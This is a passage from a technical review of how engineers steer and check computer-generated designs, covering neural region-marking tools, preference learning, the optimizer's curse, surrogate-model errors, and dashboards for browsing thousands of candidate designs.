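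The researchers used rules to generate substitutes for engineers' markings. They took 30,000 published two-dimensional designs and discarded those without distinct parts. A program then reduced each remaining design to a skeleton of lines and joints, and the researchers dropped designs whose skeletons were broken. In each design that was left, the program found the longest member (a single strut or bar), drew an ellipse around it and labelled the material inside as the region an engineer would mark. Rotated and mirrored copies brought the total to 109,722 pairs of design and label. In a separate dataset, the label marked the joint where the most members meet.

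The network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the picture step by step to capture the overall layout, and its second half enlarges it again to mark individual pixels. Links between the halves preserve detail. The network trained for 3.8 hours on 70% of the pairs. For a new design, it estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to the marked region. The software keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest estimates, finds the largest connected cluster among them and fits an ellipse around it. The engineer can move, resize or reject the ellipse.

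Ha and colleagues tested the network on 21,944 pairs not used in its training. They scored each prediction by dividing the area where it overlapped the label by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.58 for the longest member and 0.45 for the busiest joint. The network often marked several members of similar length where the label allowed only one, and some labels were wrong because the skeleton program had misread the shape. An engineer could correct many of these suggestions quickly.

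The 0.58 may still be too high. The paper reports that 2.9% of designs scored above 0.80, 38% between 0.3 and 0.5, and 16% at or below 0.20. Even if every design scored at the top of its band, the average would be only 0.60.

The 39% improvement in buckling load comes from a single demonstration on an L-shaped bracket. After 50 rounds, the network took a tenth of a second to propose an ellipse over the longest member. A user spent 15 seconds adjusting the ellipse and raised the minimum feature size inside it from 4 units to 12. The whole process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for a conventional run.

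The paper compares the time with that of a conventional run taken to completion, but it compares the buckling load with that of the unfinished layout at the pause. It also gives no figure for the stiffness lost, which was large in the 2023 buckling example. The test didn't include a run in which the user chose the region unaided, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the network.

In a second demonstration, the network picked out a joint where six members met, two of them only 20.4° apart. After the user enlarged the minimum feature size there, five members met at the joint and the smallest angle was 40.9°. Ha and colleagues reasonably infer that the part would be easier to make, but they did not make one.

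*New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) presents the system as a way to increase engineers' trust in designs produced by algorithms. Ha told Winn that engineers are "always very skeptical" of programs that produce strange-looking results. Ha and colleagues did not measure trust or engineers' performance in their study. They call it a proof of concept and leave user trials to future work.

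Each new kind of request also takes programming. Tian, Qian and Yang, in *Designer preference-driven topology optimization using a human-in-the-loop neural network*, criticize existing interactive methods because every form of interaction needs its own mathematical treatment. An engineer using HiTopAI can ask for thicker material but not for a more symmetrical bracket.

### Steering a search across many designs

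Marking a region shapes one structure, but an engineer exploring thousands of designs needs to tell the software which part of the collection to expand. Simpson's *Trade Space Exploration Using Visual Steering and Multi-Dimensional Data Visualization* describes software from Penn State that lets the user do this on plots of the designs. One command samples the design space at random. Another lets the user place a marker in an empty part of a plot, and the software evolves new designs toward it. A third searches near the Pareto front, and a fourth searches in the direction set by the user's stated weights.

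In *Evaluating the performance of visual steering commands for user-guided Pareto frontier sampling*, Carlsen, Malone and colleagues (2008) compared user steering against an unattended genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. The task was to configure a car using a model with 11 inputs, such as external dimensions and engine type, and five objectives, including acceleration, fuel economy and interior space. Two users completed eight trials, four with 5,000 simulated designs each and four with 10,000. The benchmark was a run of the genetic algorithm with 80,000 designs. The researchers scored each Pareto front by how much of a reference front it matched within a set tolerance. Steering produced four to seven times as many Pareto solutions, whichever combination of commands the users chose.

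The effect is large, but it comes from two people. Eight trials can show that those two got consistent results, but they are weak evidence of how a third person would do. Some of the gain also came from the software, because several of the commands run their own evolutionary search, of a different type from the benchmark. A fairer comparison would give the same commands to a simple automatic script. The measure is the number of designs on the front, and finding seven times as many might not change which car a user chooses.

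Some design goals, such as appearance, have no ready numerical measure. *Human-in-the-Loop Structural Optimization* (Melchiorre, Manuello Bertetto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to include a designer's taste in an evolutionary search. The designer grades the appearance of each proposed structure, and the grade becomes another objective alongside cost or environmental impact.

A search can produce tens of thousands of structures, and grading 10,000 of them at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. The software therefore groups similar designs, shows the designer a few from each group and gives their average grade to the whole group. It also estimates which variables influenced the grades most and regroups the designs by those alone. Melchiorre and colleagues hope that the predictions will eventually become accurate enough to do without the designer. Until then, a roof that the designer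 would have graded highly can get a mediocre grade because the designs shown from its group did.

*AI-driven human-in-the-loop structural optimization of gridshells* (2026), a later user study from Princeton and Turin, applies this kind of method to curved roofs made from a lattice of bars. Participants produced distinct Pareto fronts that matched their individual preferences. The paper concludes that the method successfully brings human feedback into structural optimization.

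Some of that difference is to be expected, though, because when each person's grades form one of the objectives, two people with different tastes will get different fronts even if the software learns little from the grades. A blind comparison would be more convincing, with participants choosing among roofs from their own front, someone else's front and a search without grades.

### Learning from choices between two designs

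Grading designs consistently is difficult, since a design that gets a 7 in the first hour may get a 5 in the third. Most people find it easier to say which of two designs they prefer, and a few such answers can greatly narrow the range of possible weights. In the earlier example, an engineer who prefers bracket C to B must put a weight below 0.48 on mass, and one who also prefers C to D must put a weight above 0.27 on it. Those two answers are enough to rank C first without asking the engineer to name a weight.

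This reasoning assumes that the engineer never makes a mistake. Preference-learning software usually allows for mistakes by treating each choice as a matter of probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, each design *x* has a utility *u*(*x*), and the probability that the person prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

This is the logistic function. Two designs with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility advantage of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95%, so under this model, people choose inconsistently when utilities are close and reliably when they are far apart.

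For the brackets, utility could be the negative of the weighted sum, so that higher is better, multiplied by a number that represents how consistently the engineer chooses. Suppose that number is 10 and the software considers weights on mass of 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely. An engineer with a weight of 0.3 would choose C over B 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.6 would do so 33% of the time. If the engineer picks C, the probability of the 0.3 weight rises from 50% to 69%. The software then looks for designs with high utility under its updated estimate and picks another pair for the engineer to compare. A choice between two designs that both weights rank the same way would change the estimate very little.

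Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, applied the Bradley–Terry model to choosing PC components and planning routes. Their software finds the weights that make the person's past answers most probable. It keeps a pool of ready-made candidates to shorten the wait between questions, and it uses several fitted models to decide which pair to show next. On both tasks, it chose questions faster, needed fewer of them and found better solutions than earlier methods of the same kind. The researchers compared it with other preference-learning algorithms, so the results don't show whether an engineer would do better this way than by setting weights and rerunning the tool.

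A weighted sum can't represent every preference. For example, an engineer might not care about bending below 0.5 mm but strongly object to it above that. Preferential Bayesian optimization handles such cases by fitting a flexible curve and estimating how uncertain that curve is. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that this uncertainty stays high even for designs the person has already compared. A choice gives information only about the difference in utility between designs, and adding the same amount to every design's utility wouldn't change the probability of any choice. The software therefore can't choose its next question by the same rule it would use with direct measurements.

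Preferences can also conflict with requirements. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025), the software shows a person two designs, records the choice, checks whether each design meets a fixed limit, and uses both results to pick the next pair. The application is advertising, but an engineer could use the same procedure to let people choose a bracket's shape without letting them change its strength limit.

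Evidence about how well such models predict real experts' choices comes mostly from outside engineering. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), a model predicted about 80% of experts' choices between candidate drug molecules, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers derived the pairs from rankings, which probably made the task easier. If the model has learned that an expert ranks molecule A above B and B above C, it can infer that the expert ranks A above C. An engineer giving fresh answers over a long session may be less predictable.

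### Whether early steering closes off better designs

An engineer who steers early is reacting to designs that the search has barely begun to improve. Suppose the engineer rejects bracket A because it bends too much. The software may then stop exploring very light brackets, even though that region might contain a 0.35 kg bracket that bends 0.50 mm, which would dominate B. A preference model can make this worse by predicting low utility for the whole region. The software then shows the engineer no designs from it, so the engineer has no chance to correct the prediction.

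A topology optimizer can settle into one arrangement of struts by the time they are clear enough for a person to judge. Ha and Carstensen first tried continuing from the paused layout with the new feature size, but this generally failed because the optimizer couldn't leave that arrangement. The software therefore starts again from a uniform block. The layout can then change, but the engineer's ellipse stays in place even if the new layout no longer has a weak strut there.

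The best direct test of narrowing is a Cornell experiment reported in *Side-by-side Human-Computer Design using a Tangible User Interface* (Law, Dhawan and colleagues, 2018). Its 31 participants assigned up to 12 kinds of sensor to satellites in five orbits, aiming for high scientific value at low cost. They moved blocks on a table while a screen plotted the value and cost of each arrangement. Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, watching a genetic algorithm search, and alongside a search program that kept testing small changes to their current arrangement. After each session they had up to 30 seconds to build the best design they could.

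People built designs closest to a reference Pareto front after working alongside the program, at an average distance of 0.114, compared with 0.155 after watching the algorithm and 0.167 after working alone. But people working with the program explored a narrower part of the design space and produced less diverse solutions than in either of the other conditions.

Exploration narrowed, but the final designs were still better. Neither finding is conclusive. The improvement is statistically fragile, because its one-sided p-values of 0.032 and 0.039 would exceed the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. The participants came from the general public, and experienced satellite engineers might explore differently. The program also partly caused the narrowing, because it tested only arrangements one change away from the participant's own. A program that tested very different arrangements might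 have broadened exploration instead.

A separate danger is repeating old habits, as HiTopAI illustrates. Its network learned to select the longest member, which worked in the L-bracket because that member was under compression and buckled first. A long member under tension doesn't buckle, but the network would still suggest it because its only input is a picture of the shape, without the loads. Training on real engineers' choices would replace this rule with their habits, including any preference for conventional shapes. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) deliberately reuses earlier preferences to shorten new searches. This means fewer questions for the user when the new task resembles the old ones, but it favours old solutions when a new material or manufacturing process has changed what is possible.

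Several methods keep the search broader. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) allows for one decision-maker having several distinct sets of priorities, so a few early answers needn't commit the software to a single set of weights. In *Combining structural performance and designer preferences in evolutionary design space exploration*, Mueller and Ochsendorf (2015) let the designer choose which structures to breed from and set the mutation rate, which controls how much the offspring differ from their parents. A designer who notices that the proposals all look alike can raise the rate.

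Quality-diversity search builds variety into the method. *Design Space Exploration of Shell Structures Using Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Sfikas, Liapis and colleagues, 2023) applies it to thin curved roofs. One such algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides designs into cells by chosen characteristics, such as height and span, and keeps the best design in each cell. It compares tall roofs only with other tall roofs, so a designer's early preference for low ones can't eliminate them. Someone still has to choose the characteristics, and the algorithm doesn't protect variety in any others.

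An engineer can also check directly for lost designs by running an unattended search with the same number of simulations and combining the two sets of results. If a design from the unattended search dominates the engineer's favourite from the steered search, steering has led to a worse result on the stated objectives. In the 2023 buckling example, this check would have revealed the loss if the unattended search had included buckling load as an objective. An engineer who steered toward a shape that is easier to weld may accept such a loss, but will know how large it is.

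## Checking the scores behind the ranking

Comparing a steered search with an unattended one works only if the scores are right, but every score contains some error. Sorting designs by score brings those with favourable errors to the top, so the scores of the first few designs in a very long list are the least trustworthy.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a tool generates *N* equally good brackets and scores each one with a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of *s*. If an engineer picks a bracket before seeing any scores, its score will be right on average. But the bracket at the top of the list is there only because it has the most favourable error. Its score is too high by an average of *a*(*N*) × *s*, where

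*a*(*N*) = ∫ *x* · *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single draw falls below *x*. The formula averages over every value *x* that the largest error could take, weighting each by the probability that one error equals *x* and the other *N* − 1 fall below it.

| Number of designs, *N* | *a*(*N*) | Average inflation of the top score if *s* = 5% |
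|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24.3% |

So the best of 1,000 identical brackets looks about 16% better than it is. Choosing it over the other 999 does no harm, but an engineer who compares it with the company's existing part may pay for new tooling to get a 16% improvement that doesn't exist. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between tested options, likewise distinguishes overestimating an option from choosing the wrong one, where the loss depends only on which option someone picks.

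Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name and showed that it doesn't require normal errors. Let *i* be the design with the highest score and *j* the design that is truly best. Since *i* has the higher score and *j* the higher quality,

quality(*i*) − score(*i*) ≤ quality(*j*) − score(*j*)

If every score is right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or less. The engineer should therefore expect the chosen design to fall short of its score or, at best, match it. This holds whether the errors are independent or correlated.

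Real designs differ in quality, which reduces the inflation because a design can rank first by being better. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose scores have a standard error of 1. With equal options, the top score is 0.85 too high on average and the pick is truly best a third of the time. With true values 1 apart, the top score is 0.54 too high on average and the pick is truly best 73% of the time. The original paper put the inflation in this second case at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to an error in their simulation results.

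For a long list, suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation *t*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *s*²), and error accounts on average for a share *s*² / (*t*² + *s*²) of the winner's lead over the average design. The inflation is therefore

*a*(*N*) × *s*² / √(*t*² + *s*²)

With 1,000 designs and both *s* and *t* at 5%, the top score is about 23% above average. Half of that margin, about 11.5 percentage points, is error.

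Selection can account for most of the disappointment in real decisions too. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, analysed 5,610 transport infrastructure projects, each chosen from up to 33 alternatives. They attributed about 24% of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns to systematic bias in the estimates and the rest to selection. This split depends on a statistical model, since nobody knows what the unbuilt alternatives would have cost. Even so, a disappointing result from a winning design is not enough to show that the simulator is biased.

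### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the engineer knows about the designs in general. Under the assumptions above, this means moving every score toward the average:

corrected score = average + [*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)] × (score − average)

If *s* and *t* are both 5%, a design that scores 23% above average gets a corrected score 11.5% above average. The engineer can estimate *s* by running high-fidelity checks on a random sample of designs, then estimate *t*² by subtracting *s*² from the variance of all the scores.

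If every score has the same *s*, the correction lowers the winner's expected performance but doesn't change the order. The order can change when some scores are less certain than others. Suppose one bracket scores 20% above average but has an unusual shape, for which the typical error is 10%. Another scores 15% above average, with a typical error of 3%. With *t* still at 5%, the correction reduces the first to 4% and the second to 11%, so the second now ranks higher.

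Errors in engineering scores are rarely independent. A surrogate that underestimates every bracket's deflection by 10% ranks the brackets correctly, but one that appears to meet a deflection limit may exceed it. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the shared part cancels out when designs are compared, and the inflation from selecting among equally good designs falls to *a*(*N*) × *s* × √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, selection makes the top-ranked of 1,000 designs look 7.2% too good, and the shared error comes on top of that.

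Designs in the same family can also share a scoring error. If a surrogate overrates all brackets with a thin diagonal rib, those brackets may fill the first fifty places, and checking ten of them would reveal little more than checking one.

### When the search exploits a simulator's mistakes

Random error can favour any design, but *exploitation* happens when a simulator or surrogate wrongly gives good scores to designs in one part of the design space and the search goes there because of those scores. More searching makes the problem worse. The formulas above can no longer be used to put a limit on the damage, because an error measured on ordinary designs doesn't apply to the unusual ones that the search finds.

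A surrogate can pass the usual accuracy tests and still overrate the design it ranks best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, yet none of the gain it predicts at its best point is real. The accuracy test misses the error because it covers typical cases and the optimizer picks an unusual one. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for cases where the surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost perfectly but electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin.

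Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, measured the effect on power modules, which switch heavy currents in electric vehicles. The designs varied in the material of a ceramic layer and in the thicknesses of that layer and two copper layers. One simulation takes about 2.9 hours, so Yeh trained surrogates on 48 simulated designs, searched with them, and then simulated 13 of the designs that scored well on them. Predicted warping was within 1.1% of the simulated values. Predicted stress in the brittle ceramic was 13% to 17% too low for designs that balanced the objectives, and 26% too low for the designs with the lowest predicted stress.

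Those lowest-stress designs had a predicted stress of about 9.6 megapascals and a simulated stress of about 13. Yeh's original database already contained a design at 10.6, so an engineer who cared only about ceramic stress and trusted the surrogate would have chosen a worse design over a better one. In one search method's results, 82% of the designs on the Pareto front had at least one layer at or very near its permitted limit, where training examples were scarce.

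Yeh then added the 13 checked designs to the training data and searched again. Errors for the balanced designs fell below 3%, but the lowest-stress designs were still about 10% worse than predicted, and a third round barely changed that gap.

Some designs that exploit errors in the predicted scores look wrong at a glance. In *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), every optimizer that tried to reduce a car's drag produced a car with very low predicted drag and an unrealistically drooping rear. The benchmark has no airflow simulator for checking car designs, but its automated diagnosis flagged these and recommended a minimum rear ground clearance. Aerofoils are harder to judge by eye. The prediction for the aerofoil with the best lift-to-drag ratio was off by about 9% on re-simulation, and predictions for some others that the search explored were off by as much as 18%.

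The detailed simulation may also fail to process a high-scoring design. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for aircraft wings with a high lift-to-drag ratio. Their surrogate scored a wing in about a second, while the airflow simulation used about 30 processor-core hours. One method scored 4,096 wings with the surrogate and simulated the 32 with the best scores. Over ten runs at each of three loads, 0%, 26% and 37% of the simulated wings produced a valid result.

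Using the early results to reorder the same list hardly helped, giving 0%, 27% and 35%. Using them to create new wings as well raised the shares to 4%, 77% and 77%. An engineer who finds that the top designs fail should therefore run a new search that uses those failures, instead of working further down the old list.

A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is bad. The software must first divide the air around the wing into a mesh of small cells, and many runs failed at that stage. Yang and colleagues retried 1,913 shapes that had failed, using more layers of cells, and 605 produced an acceptable mesh. They didn't simulate the airflow on the new meshes, so the quality of those wings is unknown.

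Detailed simulators can be wrong too. *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (2025) deals with fuel capsules that lasers compress for nuclear fusion. One-dimensional simulations leave out the instabilities that can ruin the compression, so a search that uses them does not select for designs that resist instability. The researchers re-ran a subset of the designs in two dimensions and trained new surrogates on the results.

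Testing on hardware can reverse a ranking made in simulation. In *In-Situ Inverse Design of a Plasma Metamaterial Beam Steering Device* (Bronstein, Harris and colleagues, 2026), 91 gas-discharge tubes steered microwaves toward one of two receivers. The researchers tuned the tubes once in a simulator and once by measuring the real device. The hardware-tuned settings looked worse in the simulator, but on the device they separated the two receivers by about 45 decibels at one frequency and 60 at another, compared with about 15 for the simulator-tuned settings. Those improvements are roughly a thousandfold and more than ten-thousandfold, respectively. The hardware figures are the best of many noisy measurements, so they too may be somewhat inflated, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

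Elsewhere, measurements have matched the simulated order. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025) describes optical chip components that researchers altered at spots with different predicted sensitivities. At one wavelength, the measured extra losses were 0.32, 2.34 and 3.65 decibels, in the predicted order, though the largest losses were worse than expected. When the gaps between losses are that wide, the order can stay correct despite large errors in the simulation.

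### What the scores leave out

The bracket rankings so far used only mass and deflection under a steady load. A bracket can have accurate, excellent scores for both and still be a poor part.

*Fatigue* is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, including loads far too small to break the part in one application. A part's life falls steeply as stress rises. If life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of stress, which is plausible for a metal, 10% more stress shortens it by 38%. Adding a fatigue score helps, but the score is itself uncertain. *Stress-constrained Topology Optimization for Metamaterial Microstructure Design* (2026) warns that different fatigue criteria can give markedly different predictions, and its model leaves out the pores and cracks that 3D printing can introduce.

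*Tolerances* matter because the factory never makes exactly the shape in the file. Suppose bracket B gets its stiffness from a flat plate 3 mm thick. Bending stiffness rises with the cube of thickness, so a plate that comes out 0.1 mm thin bends about 11% more. B's deflection would rise from 0.60 to 0.66 mm, exceeding the earlier example limit of 0.65 mm. Optimized shapes can be especially sensitive to such errors. *Toward Intelligent Electronic-Photonic Design Automation for Large-Scale Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that optimized optical devices often lose much of their performance in fabrication because they depend on very small features.

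In *assembly*, the small deviations of several parts add up, which a score for one bracket doesn't measure. If four parts are each allowed to be 0.1 mm too long, all four can pass inspection and still leave a bolt hole 0.4 mm out of place.

The search can include manufacturing limits as constraints, but *Manufacturing Complex Structures Through Interfacial Self-Organization* (2026) notes that adapting topology optimization to these limits can severely reduce its performance gains. The scores in a ranking made without them may therefore include gains that the company can't achieve in a design it can build.

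Many researchers leave fabrication until the end. *From proof of concept to practice* (2026), a review of AI-designed surfaces that control light, found that 17% of studies included manufacturability in the design process and 15% used measurements to improve later designs. In one project it covers, engineers fabricated, measured and redesigned a light coupler six times and reached a loss of 3.24 decibels, compared with 8.8 for the baseline. This raised the share of light that got through from about 13% to 47%.

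### Checking the top of the list

The first step is to estimate the uncertainty of each score. The surrogate's average error is too crude for this, because the error is usually larger near the edges of the training data. One common method is to train several surrogates and measure how much their predictions differ. Another is to use a Gaussian process, a model that gives a range with each prediction and widens it where training examples are scarce.

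A tool can also use these estimates to choose which designs need the full, compute-intensive simulation. In *Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026), a Gaussian process usually sent 9% to 15% of designs to the full simulation. A simpler rule sent 25% to 48% and produced a final design of about the same quality.

Disagreement between models is a better reason to simulate a design than to reject it. During one WingBench run, an AI agent put off testing a family of wings partly because its own extra model's predictions differed from the main surrogate's. When the agent finally simulated one of the wings, the result was 24.89, close to the surrogate's prediction of 24.85 and well above the extra model's 22.91.

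Some teams prevent the search from exploiting the surrogate's errors by limiting it to designs where the surrogate is reliable. They should state that this is the reason for the limit, because a later engineer could easily mistake it for a physical requirement. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) does this for a lift constraint, explaining that the surrogate handles the excluded designs inconsistently and that those designs may be aerodynamically acceptable.

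Next, the engineer runs high-fidelity checks on the top designs and on a random sample from the whole list, perhaps twenty of each. If the scores contain random noise, as in a randomized simulation, a fresh run of the winner gives a fair estimate. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends this for clinical trial designs. A neural surrogate normally returns the same wrong number when rerun, so its scores have to be checked against a more trustworthy source.

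The random sample shows how large ordinary errors are and whether they are mostly in one direction. It can also reveal a good design that the ranking placed too low. With 1,000 designs and *s* and *t* at 5%, random error alone should inflate the top twenty scores by about 8.5% on average. If the random designs match their scores to within 5% but the top twenty turn out 25% worse than theirs, the search has probably exploited the surrogate.

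The engineer then compares the two orders. Twenty designs make 190 pairs, and the share of pairs that keep their order is a simple measure of agreement. Some reversals are normal among top designs because their quality is so similar. If each score has an independent 5% error, two designs whose true quality differs by 2% are ranked in the right order only 61% of the time, compared with 92% for a 10% difference.

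Two designs count as tied if error alone could easily explain the gap between their scores. For two independent errors of size *s*, the threshold is a gap of about 2.8*s* (2.8 is 1.96, the usual 95% multiplier, times √2). That threshold is 14% when *s* is 5%, but under 3% for a high-fidelity check with an error of 1%. Similar designs often have similar errors, which makes small gaps between them more meaningful. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 14% threshold falls to about 6%.

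High-fidelity checks also have errors. When Yeh repeated four simulations with a finer mesh, ceramic stress changed by up to 16%, rising in some designs and falling in others. Designs whose stresses differ by less than that are effectively tied. Warping hardly depended on the mesh, but simulated warping still differed from measurements on real modules by 15% to 34%. A surrogate that matches its simulator to within 1.1% can therefore be much further from the physical part.

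A small error in the deflection figures is enough to leave brackets B and C effectively tied. With equal weights, B scored 0.33 and C scored 0.34, where lower is better. If each deflection figure has an independent error of 5%, the gap between the scores has a standard error of 0.034, more than twice the gap, and the chance that B is actually better is about 66%.

The engineer keeps checking batches further down the list until a new batch no longer changes which designs lead or tie. If the errors are random, this needn't take long. In the example of 1,000 designs, the top-ranked one is actually about 11.5% better than average. Checking the top twenty accurately and choosing the best gives a design roughly 15% better than average, while the best of all 1,000 would be about 16% better. If the search has exploited errors in the surrogate, however, further batches are likely to fail in the same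 way, and the engineer needs to retrain the surrogate and search again.

### What the checks leave open to the engineer

| Result of the checks | Likely explanation | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| One design leads by more than the error | It really is better on the scored objectives | Choose it, or choose another and accept a known loss |
| Several designs are within the error of the leader | The scores can't separate them | Choose among them for ease of manufacture, repair or appearance |
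| Top and random designs are wrong by a similar amount | The scores share a bias | Keep the order, but check the limits again |
| Random designs match their scores and top designs are far worse | The search exploited the surrogate | Choose none of the top designs on their original scores, and search again |
| The order changes with every batch | The checks are too few or too inaccurate | Use the ranking only to decide what to check next |
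| The simulation gives no valid result | The design is bad, or the simulation doesn't suit it | Set the design aside until another method can evaluate it |

A tie leaves the engineer the most freedom, since no evidence shows that one design is worse than another on the total score. But tied designs can still differ on individual objectives. B is 0.15 kg lighter than C, and this difference is reliable because software can calculate mass very accurately from the shape. The engineer still has to decide how to trade mass against the other objectives, which more simulation can't settle.

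## Reducing thousands of designs to a shortlist on screen

Even with trustworthy scores, an engineer can't examine a thousand brackets one by one. A dashboard narrows the set by hiding designs that break a limit and removing dominated ones, then sorts or groups the rest and draws them as points, lines or small pictures. The engineer may never see the designs that drop out, so the details of these steps can change which bracket the company builds.

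### Filters and sorting

A filter hides every design beyond a limit, such as all brackets heavier than 0.50 kg. It quickly shows whether any design meets several requirements at once, but it also hides designs that only just fail. Each added limit compounds the loss, so six independent limits that each keep half the designs leave about 16 out of 1,000. Loosening each limit just enough to keep 60% would leave about 47, but the filtered list doesn't show how close the additional 31 designs came to passing.

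Sorting shows the extremes of one objective and gives no information about the others. If the engineer sorts the five brackets by mass, A comes first even though it bends the most. In a list of thousands, a compromise like B could be many screens down, so the default sort order can affect whether the engineer sees it.

Removing dominated designs is less safe than it looks. It eliminates a bracket that is worse than another by only one gram and a hundredth of a millimetre, even though such differences are often smaller than the error in the scores and the eliminated bracket may be much easier to machine. Greying out dominated designs instead keeps them available with little downside.

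### Plotting the whole collection

Penn State's trade space visualizer put most of these functions into one program. A trade space is a set of possible designs and their scores. Stump, Simpson and colleagues (2003) built the interface to let engineers shop for a design, as Balling had proposed, and described it in *Design space visualization and its application to a design by shopping paradigm*. They used a satellite as their example and demonstrated the program at a spacecraft design session with Mars specialists at Lockheed Martin.

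The user starts with a model that calculates one design at a time, and the computer runs it thousands of times with different inputs. Simpson gives 3,000 to 4,000 designs as typical. The visualizer shows the results in several linked plots. When the user sets a limit in one plot, the designs that break it turn grey or vanish in all the others. The user can also shade designs by how well they match a set of weights, and mark the Pareto front. According to Penn State Applied Research Laboratory (2010), users can attach pictures, three-dimensional models and simulations to individual designs.

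The simplest of these plots is the scatter plot. It shows how the Pareto front bends, and therefore where giving up a little on one objective gains a lot on the other. But it shows only two objectives at a time. A car with mediocre acceleration and fuel economy looks like a poor choice on a plot of those two objectives, even if it has the roomiest interior in the collection. Covering every pair of ten objectives would take 45 plots.

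The visualizer's *glyph plot* shows seven quantities at once. Three determine the position of each design's marker in three dimensions, and the other four determine the marker's colour, size, transparency and orientation. People read position much more accurately than transparency, so the quantities the user assigns to the three axes tend to dominate the comparison.

Simpson lists Boeing, General Electric and General Motors among the program's users and testers. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which produces more than 50 concept designs a year, used it to explore trade spaces. The evidence that it improves decisions is weaker, since the two-person steering experiment didn't assess anyone's final choice.

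In a later experiment, reported in *The importance of training for interactive trade space exploration* (2011), novices and experts sized an engine's combustion chamber. Novices who first watched a five-minute training video got results that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The trained novices and the experts both found better designs than untrained novices, and a larger share of the designs they generated met the constraints. But the task had only one objective, so the experiment couldn't test how people choose a trade-off.

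### Browsing shapes

Plots don't show what a part looks like. *Dream Lens* (Matejka, Glueck and colleagues, 2018) describes a dashboard, built at the software company Autodesk, that gives about half the screen to pictures of the designs. The example was a 3D-printed stand that raises a computer monitor 80 mm above a desk. The researchers ran a topology optimizer with different loads and solver settings and saved the shape at each of 74 stages, producing 16,800 stands by their count, though the settings they list multiply to 16,650. The computation took four days on ten graphics processors.

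Users never saw most of these stands. The researchers kept six stages from each run, because neighbouring stages looked almost the same, and deleted designs with any property more than four standard deviations from the average. This left 1,242 designs. Six stages from 225 runs make 1,350, so the rule for extreme designs apparently removed about 108. In the later user sessions, the surviving unusual designs were among those that interested people most, so the clean-up may have deleted some of the stands that designers would most have wanted to see.

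Dream Lens opens with thumbnails of all 1,242 monitor stands, lightest first. Beside them, a strip for each property shows every stand as a dot, and dragging across part of a strip filters the collection. The thumbnails get larger as the user filters out designs, and below 100 designs they become three-dimensional models that all rotate together. The user can also stack the models into one translucent composite and filter by shape. Clicking on the composite with the "chisel" removes every stand that has material at that point. This is a natural way to ask for open space under the monitor, which would be hard to express as a number.

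For people who know what they like but not why, the software can rank by example. The user drags a few liked stands, and optionally some disliked ones, into a panel. The software rescales eight properties to run from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to those on which the liked stands are similar. It then ranks every stand by its closeness to the liked ones and distance from the disliked ones. With eight properties and only two or three examples, some similarities will be coincidences. Two stands that a user likes for their slim legs might happen to weigh the same, and the ranking would then favor other stands of similar weight. The user can inspect and change the importance given to each property.

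In a lab study, six people who had never used generative design software completed ten tasks each, such as finding stands suited to 3D printing. Nobody needed more than 95 seconds for any task, and everyone rated the dashboard easy or very easy to use. Seventeen designers then tried it in guided one-hour sessions. One said that stacking the models made the collection feel much smaller, while another complained that "a lot of things are fighting for my attention". These studies show that people can operate the dashboard after a short introduction, but not that they choose better stands with it than with a sorted table.

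In one of the demonstration tasks, pictures drew attention to an assumption that an engineer looking only at the numbers could easily have missed. The search for unusual designs turned up lopsided stands that looked as if they would tip over. The simulation had scored them as sound because the problem definition treated the feet as bolted to the desk.

A gallery thumbnail shows only one side of a part, is not a reliable guide to its strength, and may put people off a good but odd-looking design. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), designers were best at picking out the top designs when they saw only performance figures.

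### Comparing many objectives at once

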